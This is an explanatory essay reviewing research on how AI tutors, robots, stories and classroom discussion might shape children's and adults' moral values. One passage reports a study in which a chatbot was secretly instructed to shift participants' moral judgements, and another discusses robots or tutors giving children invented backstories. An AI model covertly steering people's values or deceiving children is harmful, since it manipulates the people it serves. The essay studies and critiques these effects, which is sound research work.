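Children decide whom to learn from using clues such as whether the person has been right before. Psychologists call this selective trust. In a typical experiment, a child hears someone name familiar objects correctly or incorrectly, such as by calling a ball a book. That person then names an object the child has never seen, and the researcher checks whether the child accepts the new word.

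Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* describes a version of this experiment by Li Xiaoqian and Yow Wei Quin of the Singapore University of Technology and Design, with preschoolers aged three to five. Each child met either a person or a robot. Children of all ages were willing to learn from a person or robot that had been accurate. When the speaker had made mistakes, children under about four and a half were more forgiving of the person than of the robot, while older children rejected new words from both. As children grow, they seem to pay less attention to whether the speaker is a person or a robot and more to how accurate it has been.

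An AI tutor that is right about fractions every day will soon look reliable to a child. Moral claims are harder for her to check, since nothing happens to show her that the tutor was wrong about copying. But she can compare them with what she already believes. If a doll says hitting is OK, a six-year-old who is sure that hitting is wrong will find the mistake as obvious as calling a ball a book. One child in the study by Williams and colleagues never changed an answer and kept telling the doll it was wrong.

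If children judge a source this way, a machine will have the most influence on subjects where they have no opinion yet. The Chinese textbooks worked best on such subjects. This also suggests that it would be hard for an AI system to talk children out of a basic moral rule, but fairly easy for it to give them a first opinion on eating meat or on a foreign government.

Children who trust an AI about facts may not trust it about morality at all. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed American children aged six to nine pictures of robots that looked the same except for colour. They told the children that one robot could think, remember and make choices. Another could feel happy, sad or loving and knew what was nice and what was mean, and a third could feel hunger and pain. When the robots gave different names for an unfamiliar object, children from about seven and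 a half upwards chose the thinking robot's name over the feeling robot's at least 63% of the time.

A different group of 48 children heard that each robot had given some stickers, toys or cookies to a box for children who had none, and said which robot's amount they would copy. They showed no preference between the thinking robot and the feeling robot at any age. So the thinking robot, which older children trusted more on words, had no such advantage on generosity. Most AI tutors are presented as clever, but Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi also cite earlier research in which children preferred moral advisers who understood feelings to clever ones.

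The sharing task was a weak test, however. The children never learned how much each robot had given, so they had little reason to choose one over another. They also had to pick a robot and could not choose a parent or say they would decide for themselves. The study therefore shows how children rank imaginary robots, but not whether they would treat any machine as an authority on how much to share.

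### Adults who take moral advice from AI

Researchers have tested adults much more directly, by giving them advice from language models on moral questions that people face in real life. Adults are fairly easy to influence, at least for a few minutes, even though they have firmer views than children and more practice at ignoring advice.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave British adults everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish choice to the generous one. In the first study, 189 people read advice GPT-4o had written in favour of one side. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Half had been told the advice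 came from a philosopher. They rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but did not follow the philosopher's advice more closely.

In the second study, 490 people first tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to give useless advice to half of them. For example, when asked about lazy teammates, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. It then gave everyone the same sensible-sounding advice on a moral dilemma. People who had seen the useless advice trusted the chatbot much less, but the researchers found no sign that they followed its moral advice less. Unlike the older preschoolers in Singapore, these adults apparently didn't hold a source's past mistakes against it when deciding whether to follow its advice.

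The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the advice. Selfish advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than a bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the problem. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it without weighing the argument.

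That conclusion may be a little too strong. The bare recommendation was to sell the laptop "for more money", and the restatement gave both prices, so people could already see the main reason for the selfish choice. Some may have worked out the argument themselves. The result still suggests that an AI tutor may not improve children's judgement by explaining its moral views, since a child may accept the verdict and skip the explanation.

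Other studies have also found a gap between what people say about AI and what they do with its advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) studied 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice. They moved further when the advice appealed to duties and rules than when it appealed to the best overall outcome. In four dissertation studies, Wolff found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisers. In the doll experiment, too, children's ratings of the doll's intelligence and truthfulness were unrelated to whether they followed it. A survey in which children say they don't trust AI on moral matters would therefore be weak evidence that it doesn't influence them.

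### Whether the change lasts

Most of these experiments ended within the hour, too soon to show whether a change in values lasts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested people again after two weeks. They recruited 53 adults in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, and asked them to rate eight events from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One event was a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and another was a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each event, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again.

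For four of the events, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, it stressed mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer. If the rating was below 5, it stressed harm and responsibility. After the other four events, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

| Events | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
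|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved the way the chatbot pushed them and, on average, kept moving after the conversation. Teng and colleagues describe this as a lasting change that grew stronger. But the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move that way without any persuasion, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who gave an event an 8 may have been in a bad mood or misread the question, and will probably rate it lower next time. The effect doesn't show in the row for neutral chats because those events include both high and low first ratings, and the two movements largely cancel out.

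A rough calculation shows how much regression to the mean could matter. If ratings average m, and two ratings of the same event two weeks apart have a correlation of r, then an event first rated x will on average be rated m + r(x − m) the second time. With m at 5.6 and r at 0.65, a first rating of 7.5 would fall to about 6.8 without any persuasion. Ratings fell by the same amount for the events on which the chatbot argued for leniency. Regression could explain the rise from 3.2 to 4.7, where the chatbot argued for strictness, only if r were below 0.4. That seems low for the same people rating the same events, so the shift towards strictness is harder to dismiss, though it rests on only 26 people.

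Teng and colleagues addressed this problem in a supplementary analysis. They split the neutral-chat events into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5, so that they could compare events that started on the same side of the scale. The immediate effect held up in this comparison. Right after the conversation, ratings had changed significantly more where the chatbot had argued a case than in the matching neutral-chat events, where they had hardly changed. The difference was clear when the chatbot pushed towards strictness (p = 0.008) and borderline when it pushed towards leniency (p = 0.045).

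The evidence does not clearly show a lasting effect. Between the second rating and the follow-up, ratings of the high-rated comparison events also fell significantly, while ratings of the events that the chatbot had discussed stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues read this as proof that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that part of the gap the chatbot had opened was closing. They do not report the comparison that would settle the matter, between the first ratings and those two weeks later for both sets of events. Their analysis also does not support their claim that the effect grew.

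Even the immediate change has another possible explanation. Participants discussed the immoral event with the persuasive chatbot but talked about pets or similar subjects with the neutral one. Thinking about almost any event for five minutes may lead people to see another side of it and move their ratings towards the middle of the scale, whichever way the chatbot argues. The researchers could have ruled this out by choosing the direction of persuasion at random for every event, so that the chatbot sometimes argued for raising a rating of 7 towards 9.

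Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer deserved punishment, and these ratings barely changed. They shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction straight after the conversation, but the overall effect had gone two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, people rated the act as less immoral but did not significantly lower their punishment ratings. When it argued for strictness, punishment ratings were higher at the follow-up, though not immediately after the chat. Teng and colleagues note that they had instructed the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, not punishment, and that the two are separate kinds of judgement.

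That is true, but a value is supposed to guide choices as well as judgements, and deciding on a punishment was the closest these participants came to making a choice. A person who cared less about favouritism would presumably want to punish it less. The participants also rated the same eight events each time, so the study did not test whether changes in their judgements carried over to new cases. Someone who became more lenient about the manager who promoted his relative might still condemn a teacher who favours one pupil.

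## What stories and role models can teach, and whether an AI can supply them

Adults usually teach children values with stories as well as arguments, hoping that children will copy the characters who behave well. Many experiments on stories measure what children do afterwards, such as whether they own up or share, so these experiments are better evidence about behaviour than the persuasion studies, which mostly recorded opinions.

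### From the story to the child's own conduct

Suppose the girl who copied her homework hears a story about a boy who breaks a neighbour's window. He is frightened, but he tells the neighbour, who thanks him for being honest. For the story to change what she does about the homework, she has to complete five steps. She has to follow what the boy did, see that it turned out well because he owned up, draw a lesson about honesty rather than windows, recognise that her homework is a similar case, and tell her teacher, which may get her into trouble. If 80% of the children who reach each step complete it, only about a third complete all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

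In *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information*, Strouse, Nyhout and Ganea (2018) explain why children find it hard to apply what they learn from a story to real life. Children need analogical reasoning to see that two situations with different details have the same structure, and those who know little about a subject tend to go by surface details. They also have to decide which parts of a story apply outside it. Between the ages of three and eight, children are still learning to separate fantasy from reality, and they often err by rejecting true information. A four-year-old may therefore enjoy a story about a rabbit who shares his carrots without concluding that she should share her biscuits.

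A child who learns from a real person has to go through the same steps. In *Why do We Need to Employ Exemplars in Moral Education?*, Han distinguishes imitation (copying an act) from emulation (working out the principle behind it and applying it in new situations). Only emulation would pass on a value. Han argues that examples teach morality better than rules do, partly on the grounds that AI models that learn from examples outperform those that follow written rules. That is weak evidence about children, who learn very differently from language models, so the experiments with children matter more.

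### Stories about owning up

The best-known experiment, *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014), tested 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child sat facing away from a table and tried to identify toys by their sounds. The experimenter then put out a toy whose sound gave no clue to what it was, told the child not to peek, and left for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that 198 children peeked. The experimenter came back, read the child a story, and then asked whether the child had peeked. The stories could therefore affect only whether children lied about peeking, not whether they peeked.

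Some children heard "Pinocchio", in which a puppet's nose grows when he lies, or "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which a boy lies until nobody believes him and a wolf eats him. Others heard a story in which the young George Washington admits to cutting down a cherry tree and his father praises his honesty. A control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare". Only the Washington story made children significantly more truthful. Among children who had peeked, the odds of admitting it were about three times as high as in the control group, but odds make the effect sound larger than it was. Lee and colleagues put the fall in lying at about 18%.

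Lee and colleagues then changed the ending for another 60 children, so that George lied and his father took away his axe. This version had no significant effect, and they concluded that praising honesty works better than warning against lies. Perhaps a child who has peeked already expects trouble, and a story about punishment makes her more afraid.

The experimenter also asked the children whether it was OK to lie. She told those who had heard the Washington story that she wanted them to be like George, and told the others not to be like Pinocchio or the boy who cried wolf. Some of the effect may have come from these instructions, which gave only the Washington group a model to copy.

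Two Chinese teams have since repeated the experiment with changes. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used stories about Chinese historical figures and did not ask children to be like the hero. *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour* (Liang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) used the Washington story with older children and kept the instruction to be like the hero. Sai and colleagues also summarise two studies, from Romania and Singapore, that wholly or partly failed to find the effect.

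| Study | Ages | Story in which honesty is praised | Story in which lying is punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (Lee and colleagues) | 3–7 | About 50% confessed, against about 30% of the control group | No significant effect |
| China (Sai and colleagues) | 5–6 | 36% confessed, against 8% | 14% confessed, not significantly more than 8% |
| China (Liang and colleagues) | 7–11 | 79% were honest, against 43% | No significant effect |
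| Romania | 3–6 | No effect | No effect |
| Singapore | 3–6 | An effect at ages 3–4 but not 5–6 | Not reported by Sai and colleagues |

Sai and colleagues provide the best evidence that the story itself matters, although their numbers were small (13 of 36 children confessed, against 3 of 36). In a second experiment, they skipped the story and told children that the experimenter would be happy if they told the truth. Only 14% of those who had peeked confessed. The story therefore seems to do more than remind children that adults like honesty, although it also gave them a few more minutes to think before answering.

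The large effect that Liang and colleagues found is less convincing. They counted children as honest if they truthfully said they had not peeked, although these children had nothing to confess. They also give two different figures for honesty in the same control group, 43% and 28%. They found no significant effect at age 11, but only 24 children of that age took part, about eight per story.

Sai and colleagues suggest that the Singapore result for older children arose because many in the comparison group confessed anyway. They also point out that some unsuccessful studies used stories about animals or an imaginary prince. These explanations are reasonable, but researchers can explain away almost any failure if they can choose among ages, cultures and characters after seeing the results. A story that praises honesty probably leads some young children to confess. But the Canadian and Chinese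 kindergarten experiments measured this only minutes after the story, and nobody knows whether the same children would have been more honest the next day.

### Animal characters and sharing

Many children's stories are about animals, which may make their lessons harder to apply. Nicole Larsen, Kang Lee and Patricia Ganea of the University of Toronto tested this with 96 children aged four to six (Blad 2017, *Reading & Literacy Report Roundup*). The children chose ten stickers and had a chance to give some away. One group then heard a story about sharing that had human characters, another heard the same story with animals that dressed and behaved like people, and a third heard a book about seeds. Afterwards, the children received ten more stickers and another chance to share.

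Children gave more than before after hearing about human characters and less after hearing about animals. Pacific Standard's *Anthropomorphized Animals Fail to Teach Altruism* points out that giving also fell among children who heard about seeds, probably because they were reluctant to give twice, so the drop does not show that the animal story made children selfish. University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin* adds that most children thought the animals lacked human characteristics, and that those who saw the animals as more human shared more after the animal story. This fits the idea that children need to see a character as similar to themselves to learn from it, but the children who saw the animals as more human may have differed in other ways too.

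A larger study, *The Animals in Moral Tales* (2022), did not find the same thing. It tested 179 children aged three to seven with four versions of a picture book, which was about either sharing or being busy and had either human or animal characters. Children in all four groups gave more stickers after the story than before. The sharing story with human characters did not increase giving more than the other versions did, including the two about being busy.

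Young children may not prefer to copy kind characters. Vaporova and Zmyj (2020), in *Social evaluation and imitation of prosocial and antisocial agents*, showed infants and four-year-olds videos in which one puppet helped another to open a box and a different puppet slammed it shut. Earlier experiments had found that infants preferred the helper, but here only 23 of 52 infants chose it. When the puppets demonstrated a new action, taking a mitten off a toy mouse, shaking the mitten and putting it back, neither age group was more likely to imitate the helper than the other puppet. The experiment did not test whether children would copy kindness, but it is a reason to doubt that they will copy an AI system just because it behaves nicely.

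### When children learn the wrong lesson from television

Television programmes can show more of a character's behaviour than a picture book, but children can still miss the point. Marie-Louise Mares and a colleague, Acosta, showed kindergarten children a ten-minute episode of the cartoon *Clifford the Big Red Dog*. In the episode, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *On Kids' TV, Get With the Program*, Clifford and his friends meet a three-legged dog, worry that he might make them ill, and become his friends once he explains that friendship is all he wants. Adults would see a lesson about accepting people with disabilities. According to Utne Reader's *Mixed Messages in Children's Television Programming*, many of the children focused on the fear of disease, and one said the lesson was to be careful "not to get sick, not to get germs".

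These children may have judged correctly what most of the episode was about. Drew Cingel, who studies children's media, told UC Davis that a 12-minute programme often spends nine minutes on the problem or on characters leaving someone out, and three minutes or less on the solution. In The Conversation's *How Does Children's Programming Make the Moral of the Story Stick?*, Cingel and colleagues report that several studies found children more likely to exclude others after watching an episode meant to promote inclusion. They found that showing a 30-second clip explaining the message before the episode increased kind behaviour and reduced stigma. An adult watching with the child can also explain the message.

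Programmes that show good behaviour have some effect on children. Mares (1996), in *Positive Effects of Television on Social Behavior*, combined 39 sources and found that children who saw such programmes behaved or answered better than comparison groups by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Brown and colleagues found a similar effect, 0.24, for character education. A later analysis of 72 studies linked media showing good behaviour with more helping, but not with more donating or volunteering.

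The average effect for television depends heavily on experiments in which children could copy exactly what they had just seen. In a typical experiment, a child watched someone win tokens in a game and give some to charity, then played the same game and had a chance to donate. Effects tended to be larger when the test more closely matched the behaviour on screen (a correlation of 0.33 between similarity and effect size). In a study where the test differed more from what children had seen, those who watched an episode of *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood* in which friends reassured a worried character were no more likely than other children to help repair a torn collage.

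Children also learn from bad examples, which can be at least as effective as good ones. In an experiment that Mares describes, a researcher told boys aged seven and eight not to touch an attractive toy, then left them alone with it. Boys who had seen a film of a boy leaving the toy alone typically held out for eight minutes, compared with five for those who had seen no film and three for those who had seen a boy play with it. Mares compared her average with one of 0.65 for violent television and concluded that harmful content had the stronger effect. An earlier review of 230 studies had reached the opposite conclusion, so the question remains unsettled.

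How long the effects last also varies. After 12 minutes of multicultural *Sesame Street* segments, children were more interested in playing with children of other races, but a follow-up study found that the effect was gone by the next day. *Freestyle*, a series designed to weaken gender stereotypes, still affected the attitudes of 9- to 12-year-olds nine months after they had watched it in class once a week for 13 weeks. Its effects were greatest where teachers added activities about each episode, and smallest among children who could choose whether to watch it at home. An AI tutor that offers optional moral stories is more like home viewing than the classroom program.

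### Knightly Virtues and the language of character

The Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues at the University of Birmingham designed the Knightly Virtues programme for pupils aged 9 to 11. Pupils read the stories of Gareth and Lynette (from the legends of King Arthur), El Cid, Don Quixote and *The Merchant of Venice*. They discuss eight virtues that the stories illustrate, such as courage, humility and honesty, and write in a journal about how these apply to their own lives. More than 30,000 pupils took part in the programme's first three years.

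*How to assess children's virtue literacy* (Davison, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of a virtue literacy programme with 1,089 pupils in 19 English schools. At each school, at least one class followed the programme and another did not. Before and after the programme, pupils read two short stories and answered questions, and experienced teachers marked their answers for five skills. Pupils in the programme improved more on all five, but the difference was statistically significant only for the ability to apply virtue words to themselves and to other people alive today (p < 0.001). The gain in knowledge and use of virtue language was not significant, although this was a central aim of the programme.

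The significant result is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for five tests. But the programme may not explain all of it, because the schools chose which class would take part. The two classes also came from different year groups, so one was about a year older. Davison and colleagues defend this design partly by arguing that randomised and non-randomised studies often give similar results in medicine. However, a school may well choose its keenest teacher, whose class might have improved more anyway.

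The researchers define virtue literacy as knowing, understanding and applying virtue words, and explicitly separate it from virtuous feelings and behaviour. Yet they also write that the research supports the claim that the stories "helped to develop moral character". Their measure can't support that claim, because a pupil could write an excellent paragraph about how Don Quixote's courage applies to her friendships and still say nothing when those friends bully someone.

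The vocabulary could still be useful. A girl who has learned the word "honesty" and practised applying it to her own life may be quicker to notice that copying homework is dishonest, which is the fourth step in the chain above. She may also find it easier to talk about what she did. Davison and colleagues treat literacy as something that may contribute to virtue, which is a reasonable hope. To test it, researchers would have to give both groups of pupils a chance to cheat or help someone and see whether those who write better about virtue also behave better.

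### Stories and examples from machines

An AI system can write a story in seconds with the child's name, her friends and her favourite animal in it, but this may not make the moral more effective. *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?* (Kruse, Faller and Read, 2020) tested the simplest form of personalisation with printed books. Preschool children heard a personalised story about sharing, an ordinary one, or a story on another subject, and had a chance to share stickers before and after. Children who heard the personalised story did not understand it better or share more than the others. Both sharing stories led to more detailed retellings than the control story, but neither made the children more generous.

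The test covers only superficial personalisation, so it does not rule out more ambitious claims that companies could make for AI stories. A system could write a story about copying homework for a girl who has just copied hers, which would make the analogy much easier to see. It could also ask what she thought the lesson was and correct a misunderstanding like the one about germs, or continue the same character's adventures for months. Each of these ideas fits what researchers know about how children learn from stories, but so did putting the child's name in the book. A company that says its stories build character should therefore show that children share more or lie less after hearing them than after an ordinary story. Children's enjoyment or their parents' impressions would not be enough evidence.

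AI-written stories also lack a safeguard that good television has. The Conversation describes how the makers of *Sesame Street* show material to preschoolers before broadcast and check what they learned. In 1992, they scrapped an episode about divorce because the children had misunderstood it. A story that an AI system makes up for one child gets no such test. The system's maker could test a sample of stories in advance and instruct the model to spend less time on the bad behaviour, but would not know how a particular child had understood a particular story unless the system asked her.

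Robots could set an example as well as tell stories about others. In *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) studied 86 children aged three to eight who talked with Tega, a robot controlled by a researcher. With some children, the robot matched the child's speaking speed, pitch and volume. Some were also told that it had trouble hearing and needed practice. The robot told every child a story and asked the child to tell it back. Children whose robot had both features repeated more of its phrases, saw it as more human-like and were more likely to do one of the things it asked.

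These children imitated the robot, but the experiment studied language and rapport, not values. A child who repeats a robot's phrases may also repeat "it's always best to tell the truth" without becoming more truthful. Children's conformity to robots on a task about lines is no better evidence of a lasting value. Other teams have built robots to encourage curiosity and a growth mindset, the belief that ability improves with effort. To test sharing convincingly, researchers could have the robot give away most of its stickers in front of some children and keep them in front of others, then count how many stickers each child gives away after the robot leaves the room.

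### Can an AI be a moral exemplar?

Some people would object that an AI system could never set a moral example, however well it behaved. Han, drawing on earlier work, describes moral exemplars as people who show moral excellence in every part of their lives, and a chatbot has no such life. It can't lose a friend by telling the truth, and a robot that gives away stickers had no use for them. Sacrifice matters because children often fail to act on values they already accept. A person who gives something up for a value shows that it can be done and that the value is worth the loss.

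Fictional characters don't sacrifice anything either. The story of George Washington and the cherry tree is a legend, so no boy really risked his father's anger, yet children who heard it were more likely to confess. If children can learn honesty from an invented example, they evidently don't need a role model who made a real sacrifice.

This reply shows that an AI can supply moral examples, but not that it can serve as one. In the story, George has something to lose, and any child who has been in trouble can understand why owning up is hard. An AI tutor speaking as itself faces no comparable risk. It could claim that it was once frightened to admit a mistake, but then it would be lying to the child to teach her honesty. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal faced a mild version of this problem. They considered the robot's story about its poor hearing fairly realistic, because speech recognition often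 fails, but they acknowledged that presenting the robot as interested in storytelling was deceptive.

A tutor can still set an example of honesty when this requires no sacrifice. It can admit that it got a sum wrong, say when it is unsure, or change its answer when a child gives a good reason. The child might learn from this how to admit a mistake without making excuses. But she might also reason that admitting mistakes is easy for a machine because it won't be punished. To show her that honesty can be worth the trouble, the tutor would do better to tell her about a real person who owned up and suffered for it, or leave that lesson to an adult she knows.

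## Whether moral discussion with an AI can improve children's judgement

Unlike a story, a discussion requires each child to give her own reasons and answer objections. Discussion also worked better than lectures in the trials of ethics teaching that Basarkod and colleagues pooled. An AI tutor could therefore try to improve a child's judgement by questioning her instead of telling her what is right. Schools have used moral discussion in this way since the 1970s, and much of the research on it goes back to the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg.

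### Kohlberg's stages and Blatt's method

Kohlberg studied the reasons people give for their moral judgements and identified six stages of reasoning, grouped into three levels. MoralEdK12's *Moral Development and Education* describes each level as a fundamental shift in social perspective. Open Oregon's *Theory of Moral Development* lists the concerns typical of each. At the pre-conventional level, which is common in children, people think about punishment and what they stand to gain. At the conventional level, they think about other people's approval and about law and order. At the post-conventional level, they appeal to a social contract or to universal principles. The table applies the three levels to the copied homework.

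| Level | A reason not to copy | A reason to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | I might get caught. | My friend owes me a favour. |
| Conventional | My teacher would be disappointed in me. | Good friends help each other. |
| Post-conventional | Marks are fair only if everyone can trust them. | Nobody would freely agree to a rule this unfair. |

A child can therefore move up a level without changing her mind about copying.

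*Moral Education Through the Development of the Moral Atmosphere of the School* describes how Moshe Blatt, one of Kohlberg's doctoral students, tried to advance children's reasoning by discussing invented dilemmas with his Sunday school class. In the classroom method that he and Kohlberg published in 1975, the teacher presents a dilemma with no easy answer and asks what the character should do and why. Pupils who disagree argue with each other. The teacher points out reasoning one stage above a pupil's own and asks the pupil to respond to it. In theory, a child who hears a slightly better argument notices a weakness in her own, but she can't follow an argument that is much more advanced.

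*A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion* calls this "+1" rule particularly controversial. It is hard to follow, since a teacher would have to identify the stage of each remark while keeping a class in order. A language model has only one child to attend to, but it would still need to recognise her stage and argue just above it. Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, tested the moral reasoning of four chatbots, ten times each. A high score on such a test does not show that a chatbot can adjust its arguments to a nine-year-old.

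In *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1977), ordinary teachers led the discussions. Pupils' reasoning advanced substantially in some classrooms but not in others, and was more likely to advance in classes that held more discussions.

*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985) combined 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test, which presents dilemmas, asks which considerations matter most in deciding them, and gives higher scores for choosing post-conventional ones. Dilemma discussion had an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 66th percentile. The review describes the effects as modest. Programmes of 3 to 12 weeks worked best, and adults gained more than younger people. The youngest participants were in junior high school, so the result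 may not apply to primary pupils.

Some of the improvement in such programmes may come from practising for the test. The early classroom programmes reused the dilemmas that Kohlberg had written to assess people's stage of moral reasoning.

The main criticism of the method is that better reasoning doesn't necessarily change how a child behaves. A pupil at any stage can find a reason to do what she already wants, and a pupil who argues well may just make better excuses. Reasoning should help most when a child doesn't know what is right, for example when telling the truth would get a friend into trouble.

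### Philosophy for Children in England

Philosophy for Children is a discussion programme for younger pupils that does not depend on Kohlberg's stages. Matthew Lipman developed it in New Jersey in 1970. In the English version, the teacher shows the class a story, picture or short film, and the pupils discuss a question about a concept such as truth, fairness or bullying.

Gorard, Siddiqui and See ran the first large English trial of philosophy sessions for children (*Philosophy for Children*, 2015). The pupils, mostly aged 8 to 10 at the start, had about one session a week for just under a year. The results were promising enough for the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that had paid for the trial, to fund a bigger one. Lord, Dirie and colleagues ran it (*Evaluation of philosophy for children*, 2021), and Daily Nous' *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids*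 (2021) gives its size.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 48 | 198 |
| Pupils | 3,159 | 3,601 |
| Reading, all pupils | +0.12 (about two months' extra progress) | No evidence of a gain |
| Mathematics, all pupils | +0.10 (about two months) | No evidence of a gain |
| Reading, pupils eligible for free school meals | +0.29 (about four months) | No extra progress on average |
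| Mathematics, pupils eligible for free school meals | +0.20 (about three months) | No evidence of a gain |
| Funder's rating of the evidence | Moderate | Very high |

The first result was uncertain from the start. Camden reported in the newspaper Schools Week that the trial's methods had been publicly criticised and that the charity defended them. As a rough calculation, if 10% of the variation in scores lay between schools, the 3,159 pupils provided about as much information as 420 independent ones, and chance could easily produce differences of 0.1. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores would help, but probably not enough to make gains of 0.10 and 0.12 convincing.

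In the second trial, 35 of the 75 schools assigned to the programme were not delivering it at the expected level after two years, and six of those were not using it at all. The programme might have worked better if more schools had followed it properly. But these schools had received training and continuing support, so other schools would probably struggle to follow it too. The Education Endowment Foundation removed the programme from its list of promising projects, according to its announcement *EEF publishes three new evaluation reports*.

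Reading scores don't measure moral judgement, and neither trial tested it directly. The closest measure was in the second trial, where pupils answered questions about whether they were good at explaining their ideas and could work with people who had different opinions. Pupils in the programme did no better on either question. But 96% of their teachers said that pupils had become more respectful of others' opinions. The Education Endowment Foundation suggests that single questions may be too crude to detect such a change. However, the teachers were judging a programme they had delivered themselves.

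Better measures would not necessarily show larger effects. Gorard and colleagues point out that a reasoning test used in earlier studies of the programme was written for Lipman's institute to measure the skills his course taught. Studies that used that test found larger effects than studies of literacy and numeracy. A company that wrote its own test for its AI discussion partner could get good results in the same way.

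### Changing attitudes to girls and women in India

The best evidence that classroom discussion can change a value comes from the Indian state of Haryana. In *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2021) randomly assigned 150 of 314 government schools to a programme about gender equality and followed about 14,000 pupils, who were about 12 at the start. Facilitators from the human rights organisation Breakthrough visited each school in the programme roughly every three weeks for two and a half years and led 27 sessions of 45 minutes. That is about 20 hours in total, or eight per school year, slightly less than a typical young ChatGPT user spends with the chatbot.

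In one session, pupils listed the chores that males and females did at home. When the lists showed that women and girls did most of them, the facilitator asked why, and whether that was fair. The class also discussed why women cook at home while men work as cooks in restaurants, where the job has more status. Other sessions taught practical skills, such as how a girl might persuade her parents to let her marry later.

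A few months after the programme ended, pupils' attitudes were 0.18 standard deviations more favourable to equality than those of pupils in the comparison schools. In the comparison schools, 35.4% of answers opposed equality, against 29.9% in the programme schools. Dhar and colleagues express this difference as a persuasion rate of 15.5% (5.5 divided by 35.4), which means the programme converted roughly one opposing view in six.

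Two years later the effect was still 0.16, so it had faded unusually little. Extra teaching may explain part of this, because Breakthrough returned to 59 of the schools and gave the younger pupils another module. But this averaged only about two more sessions per pupil across the whole programme group, so it is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Self-reported behaviour improved by 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations in the two surveys, but the changes depended on what pupils had the power to do. Boys, who could take on chores themselves, said they did more housework. Girls did not report doing less, which would have required someone else to agree. Only boys reported giving their older sisters more encouragement to go to college. Soon after the programme, boys and girls mixed more, and girls were more likely to do things such as walk to school alone, but girls had no more say in decisions.

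Two tests in the second survey measured pupils' behaviour directly. Girls could apply for a college scholarship, and all pupils could phone in to sign a public petition against dowries, knowing that a newspaper would print their names. Dhar and colleagues found only weak evidence that the programme increased either. They also checked whether pupils were answering survey questions to please the researchers. Before the programme, pupils had said whether implausibly virtuous descriptions applied to them, such as never being irritated when people ask for favours. The programme had a similar effect on pupils who claimed many of these traits and on those who claimed few, so a wish to please the researchers is less likely to explain the effect.

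The programme, like the Chinese textbooks, may have succeeded because it gave many participants a view they did not already hold. At the start, about 80% of boys and 60% of girls thought a woman's most important role was to be a good homemaker. But the facilitators also taught facts and openly supported equality, and no group received the same message in lectures, so the trial could not isolate the effect of open discussion. It is good evidence for discussion led by someone with a declared position, but weaker evidence for a chatbot that only asks questions.

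### The Socratic assistant

Some philosophers want an AI to improve people's moral judgement through discussion. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Lara and Deckers reject systems that tell people what to do, partly because people who stop making moral decisions may lose the skill. They also reject systems that ask users to choose their values from a list and then recommend whatever fits those values. A user of such a system has little reason to question her values, and if it broke down, she might decide no better than before.

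Their alternative is named after Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife helping others give birth to their own ideas. The user always has "the first and the final word". She proposes an answer, and the assistant checks whether her facts are right, her words clear and her arguments consistent. It might ask what she means by a word, whether she has a better reason, or whether she realises two of her claims contradict each other. It could also tell her how common her view is, warn her that she is too tired to decide well, and help her work out how to act on her decision.

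Lara later developed the idea into SocrAI, which adds exercises in imagining what other people think and feel, though it does not require the user to sympathise with them. Nautilus (2026) reported that nobody had developed SocrAI commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara about it.

Such an assistant would have practical advantages for children. It would not lose patience if a child kept giving the same bad reason. She could take as long as she needed to answer, whereas in class a quicker pupil would answer first. She could also test an argument she was unsure of, or admit to something shameful, without classmates laughing at her.

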